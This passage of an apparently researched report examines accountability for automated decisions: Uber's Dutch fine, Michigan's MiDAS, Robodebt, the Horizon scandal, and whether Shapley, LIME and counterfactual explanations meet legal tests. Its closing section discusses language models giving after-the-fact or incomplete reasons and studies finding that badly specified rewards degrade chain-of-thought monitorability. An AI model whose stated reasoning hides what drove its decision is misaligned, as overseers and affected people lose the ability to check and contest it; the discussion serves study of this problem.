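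The judge held that Uber owed the drivers €584,000, or €4,000 a day for 146 days. The penalty would keep growing until Uber complied, and she refused to cap it. She suggested that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing how its business makes money. The court could enforce its order because it had specified what information was missing. If it had asked only for "meaningful information", it might have found it harder to reject a longer description of the review team.

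### The 2026 fine

The Dutch data protection authority was meanwhile investigating complaints from 171 French drivers. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, had taken these to the French regulator in 2020, and the case passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In a decision dated 17 August 2026 and announced on 21 August, the authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for its conduct between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that Uber had made unlawful automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them.

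CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator, explains that Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers flagged for suspected fraud. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the suspected fraud included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them.

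The second finding rests on Article 13, under which Uber should have told drivers about the automated decisions before it blocked anyone. The Amsterdam court had considered what Uber had to tell drivers who requested information under Article 15 after losing their accounts.

Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations, suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and drivers could dispute them. This contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings but does not rebut its finding on temporary blocks. Even a short suspension may leave a driver struggling to pay the rent, though a ten-minute block would be harder to call a significant effect.

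Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure understates how many drivers were affected, since it covers one year and leaves out everyone blocked on suspicion of fraud. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, about €44.5 billion in 2025. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, or about €1.78 billion, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), so the fine was a little under half the maximum.

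Uber has stopped the conduct and appealed. As of October 2026, no court had made a final decision, so the fine may still be reduced or cancelled.

The fine does not compensate any drivers or explain why Uber blocked them. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers request their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. In a separate collective action, Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* alleges that Uber's software makes unlawful automated decisions about pay and trip allocation. It cites a preliminary estimate, by economists the foundation hired, that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch sample earned less per hour as a result. No court has ruled on these claims.

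### What a company must show about its reviewers

A company that says a person made the decision needs evidence of what that person saw and could change. Going by the appeal judgment, Uber would have done better with records of:

- who reviewed each case, and what training they had;
- what they looked at besides the software's flag;
- whether they had the authority to reject the flag, and how often they did;
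- what the driver said in reply.

In March 2025, the Dutch authority published similar draft guidance. PPC Land reports that it requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to use that authority when warranted.

The rate at which reviewers reject flags is useful, but it doesn't show how many innocent drivers they miss. Suppose the software flags 1,000 drivers and the reviewers clear 10 of them, a rate of 1%. If 12 were innocent, the reviewers did well, but if 200 were innocent, they missed at least 190. A company could test its reviewers by mixing in some cases that it knows to be innocent and counting how many they clear. Nobody seems to have asked Uber for this kind of validation evidence about the human part of its system.

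### Changes to Article 22

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. The new articles generally permit significant automated decisions unless they involve sensitive data, as Rijo explains. The company must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. A British company can therefore let software block a driver first and have an employee review the case afterwards. A decision still counts as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement, so the question about Uber's reviewers would arise under the new law too.

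In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a smaller change in its Digital Omnibus. Article 22 would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and a company could meet the contract condition even if a person could have made the decision. According to PPC Land, the Uber case would have looked different under that text. That is probably true of the first finding, because Uber could have argued that it needed automatic blocks to perform its contracts with drivers. Uber would have had more trouble with the second finding, because it would still have had to inform the drivers.

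As of October 2026, the proposal had not become law and Article 22 was still in force in its original form. The Council's compromise draft appeared to drop the change.

The Platform Work Directive, a more specific law, may soon matter more to drivers in the EU. It gave member states until 2 December 2026 to require that a human make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. Workers also get a right to written reasons, even where software only supported the decision. A driver would therefore not lose the right to an explanation just because someone had interviewed him before the decision.

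## How authorities got an account of systems that failed

Each driver blocked by Uber wanted to know why its software had flagged him. When a system wrongs tens of thousands of people in the same way, explaining one person's result does little for the others. A root cause analysis is needed to find out what is wrong with the system and why the people running it kept using it. Lawsuits over cuts to people's care exposed faults in Idaho's and Arkansas's benefits tools. Three larger failures, in Michigan, Australia and the United Kingdom, were harder to investigate because the organisation making the accusations also held most of the evidence. Each organisation treated a mismatch between two figures as proof that someone had lied, owed money or stolen it.

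### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's state auditor found that the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years, according to an explainer from the University of Michigan (2024). The agency hired contractors to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $47 million and started deciding fraud cases in October 2013.

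Federal court rulings describe how it worked:

1. MiDAS compared what people had told the agency with records from employers and government bodies. It averaged a person's income over a quarter and spread the average across every week, even if the person had truthfully reported earning nothing in some weeks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.
2. If the figures did not match, MiDAS sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire without explaining what had caused the suspicion. One question asked whether the person had intentionally provided false information.
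3. If the person chose certain answers, or did not reply within ten days, MiDAS recorded that they had knowingly committed fraud.
4. The system then started collecting the money, for example by intercepting tax refunds or taking part of the person's wages.

The third step treated a failure to respond as proof of intent, although many people never saw the questionnaire. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, noted that MiDAS sent it to people's online accounts with the agency and reviewed claims from as early as six years before the system began operating. Suppose a woman found a job in 2011 and stopped claiming. In 2014 a questionnaire arrives in an account she has had no reason to open for three years, and ten days later the agency records that she committed fraud. She may find out only when her tax refund doesn't arrive.

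The 2019 ruling came early in the case, when the judges had to assume the plaintiffs' account was true. But the same court's 2023 ruling, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Justia, 2023), came after both sides had gathered evidence, and it also described how an unreturned questionnaire led to a fraud finding.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, and Michigan's unemployment agency told tens of thousands of people that they had lied. The agency later reviewed some of the cases at the request of Congressman Sander Levin. In December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had been wrong in 93% of the cases reviewed. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) put the count at 20,965 out of 22,427.

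The 93% often quoted as the error rate of MiDAS covers fewer than half of the flagged cases. By May 2017 the agency was partway through another 28,000 or so and had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Even that rate is dreadful for a finding that someone deliberately broke the law. The final tally that August covered more than 62,000 people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported that the agency reversed about 44,000 of these cases, or 70%, and was refunding $20.8 million.

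Rechecking files shows how often a program was wrong, but not necessarily why. The Detroit Free Press used Michigan's freedom of information law to get records that pointed to a fault in importing data. MiDAS had often accused people without having all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The rule that an unanswered questionnaire meant fraud was a separate cause, and engineers could have repaired the import fault without changing that rule.

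### Who answered for MiDAS

In the *Cahoo* litigation, people accused of fraud sued agency officials and the contractors. The officials blamed the program, and in 2019 the Sixth Circuit rebuked them because they were the ones "implementing, overseeing and continuing" it, according to the Sugar Law Center's *Seeking Accountability For Victims of Unemployment Insurance Fraud Scheme* (2019). The court let the due process claims against them proceed. If the plaintiffs' account was right, the agency had taken people's money without adequate notice or a chance to be heard, which US courts had prohibited for decades.

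The officials eventually won in June 2023, when a divided panel sharply criticised the system but held that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury (Ferguson, 2023, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*). Suing officials personally is difficult in cases like this because a plaintiff has to show what each official did, and many people built and ran the program.

Grant Bauserman and two others had more success by suing the agency itself. The agency argued that they had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court counted the time from when the state took their money, which kept two of the three in the case. This matters for people whose notice went to a dormant account. In July 2022 the court held in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people can claim damages from the state for due process violations if they have no other adequate remedy. The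 vote was 4–3, and the ruling affected about 40,000 workers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022).

The practical fixes came from a separate lawsuit, which the agency settled in early 2017. They included clearer forms, a chance to confirm the wages people entered when they applied, and no collection while an appeal was pending. Checking wages at the application stage might have caught many mismatches before they led to accusations.

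### Robodebt's averages

Australia made the same mistake on a larger scale with a scheme known as Robodebt. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government took people's income from tax records, divided it evenly across fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

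Suppose a woman works for half the year and claims benefits for the other half, when she has no job. She reports her income correctly:

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 each | Nothing |
| What averaging shows | A$1,000 each | A$1,000 each |

The tax office records a total of A$26,000 for her (13 × A$2,000), which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. She therefore appears to have hidden A$13,000 during her 13 fortnights on benefits. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in all, although she owes nothing.

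Someone who actually earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it would have the same annual total, so the total cannot show which of them was honest. It may be a good reason to ask for payslips, but it cannot prove a debt. Under Robodebt, the person had to explain the discrepancy, and if she did not provide enough information, the government decided she owed the money. She might have needed payslips from several years earlier, perhaps from an employer that had since closed.

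The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It took some of the recovered money from their later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

### What the Australian government knew

Anyone who understood the averaging used in Robodebt could see its fault without the source code. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews benefit decisions, rejected averaging as a basis for debts in many cases. But each decision dealt with one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions and the government did not appeal them, so no court had to rule on the method.

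Deanna Amato finally brought the question to the Federal Court, with help from Victoria's legal aid service. In November 2019 the government conceded that it had no evidence that could support her debt, which it had calculated from averaged income. The court made a declaration to that effect with both sides' consent.

Katherine Prygodicz and others started a class action the same month. According to Maurice Blackburn's *Robodebt class action settlement approved*, the government admitted during the case that it had no proper legal basis for the debts. It still denied liability for damages, and it settled in November 2020. Justice Murphy approved the A$112 million settlement the following June. Judging only from the evidence in the court file, he thought ministers and officials should have known that averaging was flawed, but he saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful.

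A Royal Commission, which can compel witnesses and documents, reported in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income could not support a debt without a change in the law. The proposal to ministers left out this warning and stated that the way the government assessed income would not change. In fact, staff had previously tried to get payslips or contact employers, and had relied on averages much less. In 2018, draft advice from an outside law firm also concluded that the debts were unlawful, but the department never asked the firm to finalise it.

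This evidence reopened the class action. In June 2026 Justice Beach set aside the 2021 settlement, with the consent of both sides, and approved a new one providing A$475 million in compensation, before deductions for the litigation funder and some other costs. The new settlement added a claim for misfeasance in public office, which applies to officials who know they are acting unlawfully or are recklessly indifferent to it. It also covered people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone in the class. The judge strongly criticised ministers and officials, but he did not hold a trial on what each of them knew.

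### Horizon's missing money

The Post Office introduced Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in branches across the United Kingdom from 1999. Horizon recorded a branch's transactions and calculated how much cash it should have. The subpostmaster who ran the branch then counted how much was there:

shortfall = cash that Horizon expects − cash counted

Suppose Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, shows that a branch should have £12,000 in cash, but the subpostmaster counts £9,000. She may have stolen the money or handed a customer too much, or Horizon may have recorded a £3,000 deposit twice. The shortfall alone cannot prove theft. The Post Office nevertheless used such shortfalls to prosecute hundreds of people (Bentham's Gaze, *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*), some of whom went to prison.

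The Post Office maintained that Horizon was robust and that nobody could alter a branch's records from outside. A group of 555 claimants disputed this in the High Court in London, and Mr Justice Fraser held a trial in 2019 about the software itself. The High Court issued *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) on 16 December.

Much of the evidence came from records of individual incidents and from Fujitsu's "known error log", in which its engineers described faults and how to deal with them. The Post Office had resisted disclosing the log and questioned its relevance. In one incident, at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, someone transferring £8,000 pressed the Enter key repeatedly because the screen did not respond. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

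The evidence about remote access came from witnesses. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that staff had been able to change branch accounts from Fujitsu's offices. Fujitsu's witnesses at first disputed parts of his account and later had to correct their own. The judge found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete branch data without the subpostmaster knowing. A subpostmaster might therefore have been telling the truth when she denied making a transaction that Horizon recorded under her name.

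After going through the logs, the two sides' computing experts agreed that there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 separate bugs that had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. They disagreed about how much this mattered. Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert, used averages to calculate that bugs were very unlikely to explain the claimants' losses, but the judge rejected the assumptions behind the calculation.

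The average error rate can be badly misleading here, because the Post Office prosecuted people with shortfalls rather than people chosen at random. Suppose bugs cause shortfalls in 3,000 of 3 million monthly accounts, or 1 in 1,000. If theft and ordinary mistakes cause another 3,000 shortfalls, bugs cause half of all shortfalls.

The judge concluded that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was not remotely robust, and that its successor had serious problems too. He found that bugs had caused shortfalls many times. He did not decide what had happened in every claimant's branch, and the parties settled before a later trial could do so. His findings were still enough to undermine the prosecutions, because the burden of ruling out a computer error falls on the prosecutor. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

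The appeals also revealed that in July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, had advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who gave evidence in its prosecutions had known of bugs and failed to mention them. Convicted subpostmasters learned of this advice more than seven years later. Criminal responsibility remains unsettled. Police said in late November 2026 that their investigation was focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

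### The presumption that computers work

English law made the Post Office's prosecutions easier. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party relying on a computer record to prove that the computer had been working properly. As the UK government explained when it launched a review in January 2025, Parliament repealed the section, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it was not.

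To rebut the presumption in practice, a defendant needs evidence of a fault. That evidence is probably in the supplier's error log, but to get the log she has to persuade a court that there may have been a fault. A subpostmaster who could only say that the figures looked wrong had little chance of doing so.

Baroness Chakrabarti tried to remove the presumption through the Victims and Courts Bill. An amendment in February 2026 would have brought back section 69. A milder version in March would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it or could reasonably do so, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew it after the minister offered to pursue the problem through court procedure rules and guidance. During the debate, Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter in which the minister said that France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and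 that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). He observed that criminal justice had not ground to a halt in either country.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the procedure rules, was more cautious. In May 2026 it discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked correctly, according to the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026). It approved a narrower proposal for consultation with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The proposal would change the hearsay rules to encourage parties to meet conditions already in statute. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which came into force on 5 October, did not change the hearsay rules, so the presumption still applies.

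The committee's concern is reasonable for section 69, since prosecutors use phone records, card payments and camera timestamps constantly and hardly anyone disputes them. The concern is weaker against the March amendment, which would have admitted unchallenged evidence. But that amendment would have left much of the detail to court rules, and Baroness Kidron asked how someone could make their case without proper access to the system. One answer would be to require disclosure of the error log, the change history and any record of remote access once a defendant disputes a figure the case depends on. The New Jersey court in *Pickett* ordered something similar for the DNA program TrueAllele.

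According to National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*, the government cautioned that changing this presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. The Clarke advice supports this. But a defendant with a right to see the error log would depend less on the prosecutor's honesty.

The same argument continues over Capture, software that some Post Office branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish told the Lords in March that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal, although the government had agreed to compensate its victims. By November the appeal court had received a third conviction to review.

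### Who could compel the evidence

| System | First official account | What settled the cause | Who obtained it | Time from launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Claimants had knowingly lied | Rechecked cases, agency records, and the program's rules | The agency, after a congressman's request; a newspaper, under freedom of information law; plaintiffs, through the courts | Just over 3 years to the first review, nearly 4 to the last |
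| Robodebt | People had failed to declare income, and the method was not new | The arithmetic, then internal legal advice, policy papers and testimony | Amato's lawsuit forced the concession; the Royal Commission compelled the rest | Over 4 years to the concession, 8 to the Commission's report |
| Horizon | Money was missing, the software was robust, and nobody could alter branch records remotely | The error log, incident records, an engineer's testimony and expert analysis | Claimants, through High Court disclosure; convicted subpostmasters, through their appeals | About 20 years to the judgment |

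The length of these delays had little to do with the software's complexity. Robodebt's calculation was simple division, yet stopping it took more than four years. Its victims could show that averaging was wrong without internal records, but not that officials had been warned. The subpostmasters needed Fujitsu's records even to show that the software was faulty.

The most persuasive evidence was usually written before any dispute began. Fujitsu's engineers kept the error log to support the software, and the Australian lawyers wrote their 2014 advice to help colleagues plan a policy. Neither group had a reason to make the system look better than it was. Statements that organisations prepared for courts and the public were often wrong, and some went uncorrected for years. An investigator should therefore ask for the working records first and check the official explanation against them.

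The power to demand records helps only if the authority uses it. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who can demand departments' documents, investigated Robodebt in 2017. The government cited the resulting report to defend the scheme, which ran for another two and a half years. The Royal Commission found that the departments had misled the Ombudsman about the legal advice, and that the Ombudsman's office had not used its powers to make them produce documents.

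## Whether technical explanation methods meet the courts' tests

Robodebt spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights, and anyone who knew that rule could explain thousands of false debts. A model trained on data may have no rule short enough to find. When an organisation refuses someone based on such a model's output, it has to run further software to work out why the model produced that output. Engineers mostly use three kinds of tool: Shapley-value attribution, local surrogate models and counterfactual search. These tools can produce statements about the same refusal that are all true but seem to contradict each other.

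### How the tools work

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among the players. In a credit model, the players are the facts about an applicant, and the winnings are the difference between her score and that of a reference applicant, such as someone the lender would approve. A program replaces the reference applicant's facts with hers one at a time and records how far each one moves the score. Those amounts depend on the order, so the program averages them over every possible order. Thirty facts can be combined in more than a billion ways, so programs usually estimate the average.

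*SHARC* (2026), a paper on models that banks use to calculate their capital, names four properties that single out this way of dividing a score:

- The contributions add up to the whole difference (efficiency).
- Facts with the same effect get the same contribution (symmetry).
- A fact that never affects the result gets zero (dummy player).
- If a model is the sum of two smaller models, each fact's contribution is the sum of its contributions in those two (additivity).

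A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the complex one for people similar to the applicant. The best-known program of this kind, LIME, invents many variations on her application, runs them all through the real model, and fits a formula to the results:

approximate score = *w*₀ + (*w*₁ × income) + (*w*₂ × debts) + …

The weights show which facts matter in her neighbourhood and in which direction. Whoever runs the program chooses the size of that neighbourhood. The program picks its variations at random, so two runs can give somewhat different weights. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) notes concerns about LIME's stability.

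Counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. If *x* is the applicant's data, the program searches for an altered version *x*′ that

minimises distance(*x*, *x*′), subject to decision(*x*′) ≠ decision(*x*)

Someone has to define the distance between a person's actual circumstances and the counterfactual ones. It isn't obvious whether €2,000 more income is a bigger change than one credit card fewer, and Huang and Grote (2026) acknowledge in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that people dispute whether a sensible measure exists.

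### One refusal, four correct answers

Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone who has an unpaid bill or has spent less than a year in their job. The model outputs 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. One applicant meets both conditions for refusal, and the reference applicant meets neither.

If the program adds the unpaid bill first, the result goes from 0 to 1, and adding the short job then changes nothing. If it adds the job first, the job makes all the difference and the bill makes none. The Shapley value is the average:

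contribution of the bill = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5

The job also gets 0.5. But the model still refuses her if the lender removes only one of the two defects, so testing them one at a time gives each an effect of 0. A counterfactual search finds that both must change.

The surrogate's weights depend on the neighbourhood, the set of variations on the applicant that the program generates. The bill affects the decision only in variations where the job problem is absent. If the program removes each defect independently in half of the variations, each defect gets a weight of 0.5. If it stays closer to the real applicant and removes each defect in only a tenth of them, each defect gets 0.1.

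| What someone might want to know | Method | Unpaid bill | Short time in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of the refusal belongs to each defect? | Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What would change if this defect alone disappeared? | Removing one at a time | 0 | 0 |
| How much does each defect matter among similar applicants? | Local surrogate | 0.5 or 0.1 | 0.5 or 0.1 |
| What is the smallest change that would get her approved? | Counterfactual search | Must go | Must go |

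All of these explanations are correct. Suppose the bill belongs to another woman with the same name. The Shapley value gives the applicant a reason to check the record. She might conclude from the zero that the bill was irrelevant, so the Bayreuth court's method works only if SCHUFA removes overlapping items together. The counterfactual shows her that getting the bill deleted will not be enough.

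The applicant would learn most from being told, "We refuse anyone with an unpaid bill or less than a year in their job, and you have both." None of the four methods produces that sentence. The lender could get it by running the model on all four combinations of having or not having each defect. With 20 yes-or-no facts, there are more than a million combinations. A computer can run them all, but the lender can summarize the results in a letter only if they follow a simple pattern.

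### Choosing the reasons for a refusal letter

Engineers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaved. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the tests are:

sufficiency = score − score with only the named facts

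comprehensiveness = score − score without the named facts

A faithful explanation should have a low sufficiency figure, because the facts it names are enough to produce the result, and a high comprehensiveness figure, because the result depends on those facts. The explanation "we refused you because of the unpaid bill" scores 0 on both, which is the best possible figure for sufficiency and the worst for comprehensiveness. The model still refuses the applicant when the bill is her only defect, and it also refuses her without the bill. A regulator that demands "faithful" explanations therefore also has to choose a test. Shanklin and his co-authors argue that the choice should depend on what the explanation is for.

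The main example is the notice American lenders send after refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to pick the "principal reasons" that Regulation B requires, and the bank later applied for a patent. Their method groups related data into factors that a notice can name, then lists the factors with the largest contributions.

Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant for whom this goes wrong. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise her risk score by 4 points, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent enquiries add 2.5 points, whatever else is in the file.

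| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in risk score if this factor alone improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A letter that lists only two reasons would name missed payments and enquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help her more. If the lender had the wrong figure for her use of credit, the letter wouldn't prompt her to check it.

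Removing one factor at a time finds what matters for this applicant, but it finds nothing in the example of the bill and the job. No single ranking works for both. The official commentary on Regulation B forbids leaving out a principal reason, but it does not specify how to rank factors that work only in combination. A careful lender could calculate both columns and also test pairs of factors, which would take little computing time, but the letter might then need more than two reasons.

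### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

The CJEU required explanations mainly so that people could contest decisions. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) found that popular methods such as counterfactuals, LIME and the related Anchors can show that a model makes a mistake on some case similar to the applicant's, but cannot establish that it made a mistake in her case.

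A rejected applicant might learn from a counterfactual explanation that the lender would have approved her with €10 more income. She may reasonably think that two such similar people should get the same answer. If so, the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be approving the richer one. Different decisions for similar applicants are also sometimes justified, for example when one is 17 and the other is 18 and can legally sign the contract. Similarly, if LIME shows that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances, the model has probably learned something false, but it could still be right to refuse this person.

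Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision:

- **Wrong data.** The applicant proves that the lender had a fact wrong, and the model gives a different result with the right one.
- **Disagreement between equally good models.** Suppose the lender trains 100 models that perform equally well and differ only in choices such as the random numbers used in training. If 70 refuse her and 30 approve her, at least 30 of them are wrong about her, whichever answer is right.
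- **Facts the model never considered.** A student whom software accuses of cheating might produce dated drafts of her essay.

Wrong data is the most convincing of these, because the lender could dispute it only by doubting its own model. But correcting the data does not always change the result. The woman with someone else's unpaid bill can prove the mistake, but the model will still refuse her because of her job. Disagreement between models is weaker evidence. It shows that the lender's answer was partly luck, which is a good reason for a person to look at the file, but most of the models in the example agree with the refusal.

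The finding about counterfactuals is also narrow, because the German researchers measure error by the lender's aim of predicting who will repay and deliberately leave ethical objections aside. A person may also contest a decision because it rests on an unlawful criterion, and a counterfactual can be excellent evidence of that. If changing only an applicant's sex from female to male turns a refusal into an approval, she has a strong complaint whether or not she would have repaid the loan.

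Huang and Grote also doubt that people can find errors in data or computation this way. They propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, and the German researchers recommend something similar. The woman with two defects would need to ask about only three cases: without the bill, without the job problem, and without both. Langenbucher and Bauer had worried that companies would choose flattering counterfactuals, but this proposal would let the applicant choose them. Companies may object that competitors could reconstruct the model from the answers. Limiting the number of questions makes this harder, though a competitor could still collect answers from many applicants.

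### What researchers have found about the legal fit

A systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that the academic literature meant to connect law and explanation methods mostly fails to do so, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). In an earlier paper, *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues concluded that each field of law requires different properties from an explanation. They found that existing methods did not fully meet these requirements, particularly on whether an explanation is correct and how confident anyone can be in it. Lenders seldom have to address confidence, but if a second run of the same program would put the reasons in a different order, the applicant should know that the ranking is unreliable.

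*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) translates the EU's AI law into technical properties, such as faithfulness and robustness, and ranks explanation methods by how well they provide these properties. The ranking could help a company choose a tool, but it would not help a court decide whether the explanation in a particular letter is true, because a generally faithful method can still explain one case badly.

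There is also a mathematical limit on how simple an accurate explanation can be. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) points out that keeping an explanation's error within a given bound requires a minimum complexity, so nobody can comply if a regulator demands a simpler explanation within the same bound. The CJEU requires explanations that are both intelligible and true, but it set no numerical limits, and a company has to explain only one person's result. Even a model with a million weights may have refused somebody for a reason as simple as an unpaid bill. The limit matters when a decision did depend on many facts in complicated combinations.

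Górski thinks technical explanations can become a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies with the law but the customer learns nothing useful. In studies he cites, lawyers were unsure what to make of texts in which software had highlighted the words that most influenced a model, and tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the arguments they normally work with. Those studies tested professionals reading highlighted text, so they may not be a good guide to how a borrower would understand a clear sentence. But they suggest that a company should not paste a program's output into a letter.

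Banks have started using language models to turn Shapley values and rule outputs into plain sentences for their staff. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* warns that these sentences can be plausible without being faithful to the underlying model. A letter written this way may therefore be easier to understand than a table of contributions but less accurate.

### Three kinds of evidence from a language model

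The problem is harder when a language model makes or recommends the decision itself. Suppose an insurer gives one a claim file, and it recommends refusing the claim. An investigator who wants to know why could look at three things:

| Evidence | What it consists of | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | The model's answer when someone asks it why it refused the claim | The model writes this afterwards, and the reason may have played no part in the decision |
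| Written reasoning | The text the model produces on the way to its answer, often called a chain of thought | It may leave out something that affected the answer |
| Internal activity | The numbers the network computes while producing its answer | People cannot read it directly, and the tools for interpreting it make mistakes |

The model's stated reasons are the weakest evidence. They resemble the claim that COMPAS had made no difference, which the judge in *Loomis* made after sentencing to defend the sentence. An investigator can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites and running the model on the file again. If the stated reason is a missing receipt and the model still refuses the claim once the receipt is added, the reason is either false or incomplete. It may be only incomplete, because the file may contain two defects that are each enough for a refusal.

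The written reasoning is better evidence, since the model produces it before the answer and can use it to reach the answer. It is somewhat like Fujitsu's error log, which engineers kept for their own work before any dispute began. But the engineers wanted their log to be accurate, and nothing guarantees that a model's reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions, the last of which is that the monitor catches the harm. If any condition is not met, monitoring can fail.

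Training can cause such failures. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that badly specified rewards make written reasoning less useful to a monitor. It also lists other concerns, including training that puts pressure on the reasoning itself and models that reason internally instead of in text. Written reasoning may therefore become less complete as training methods change. An investigator still has an obvious lead if the reasoning mentions the claimant's nationality, but leaving it out is poor evidence that nationality had no effect.

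The insurer may not have the model's full reasoning anyway. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed what developers offered customers in May 2026. OpenAI provided summaries of its models' reasoning and withheld the original text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offered full text or summaries, but some of its most capable models omitted the reasoning by default. A model writes the summary and may leave out the sentence that matters. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observes more generally that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence. The CJEU faced the same problem in the SCHUFA case, where the credit bureau was in the position that the model's developer is in here.

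A model's internal activity is the closest evidence of how it reached an answer, because that activity consists of the numbers that produce the answer. Anthropic has found what it describes as a workspace inside Claude, containing material that does not appear in the model's output. It has also trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. These translations could be very useful to an investigator, but a model generates them, and they may be wrong even when they are readable.

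The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how one team that studies what happens inside these networks moved to a "more pragmatic vision", in which researchers test their methods on tasks tied to safety problems in current models.

A court would be unwise to accept any of the three methods alone as proof. An investigator can use each to form a suspicion, then test that suspicion on the model. If the model's written reasoning or a translation of its internal activity suggests that nationality mattered, the investigator can change the nationality in 200 claim files and count how many recommendations change. The test requires access to the same version of the model with the same instructions, so the insurer should keep a record of both.

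### Usable reasons and "actually applied"

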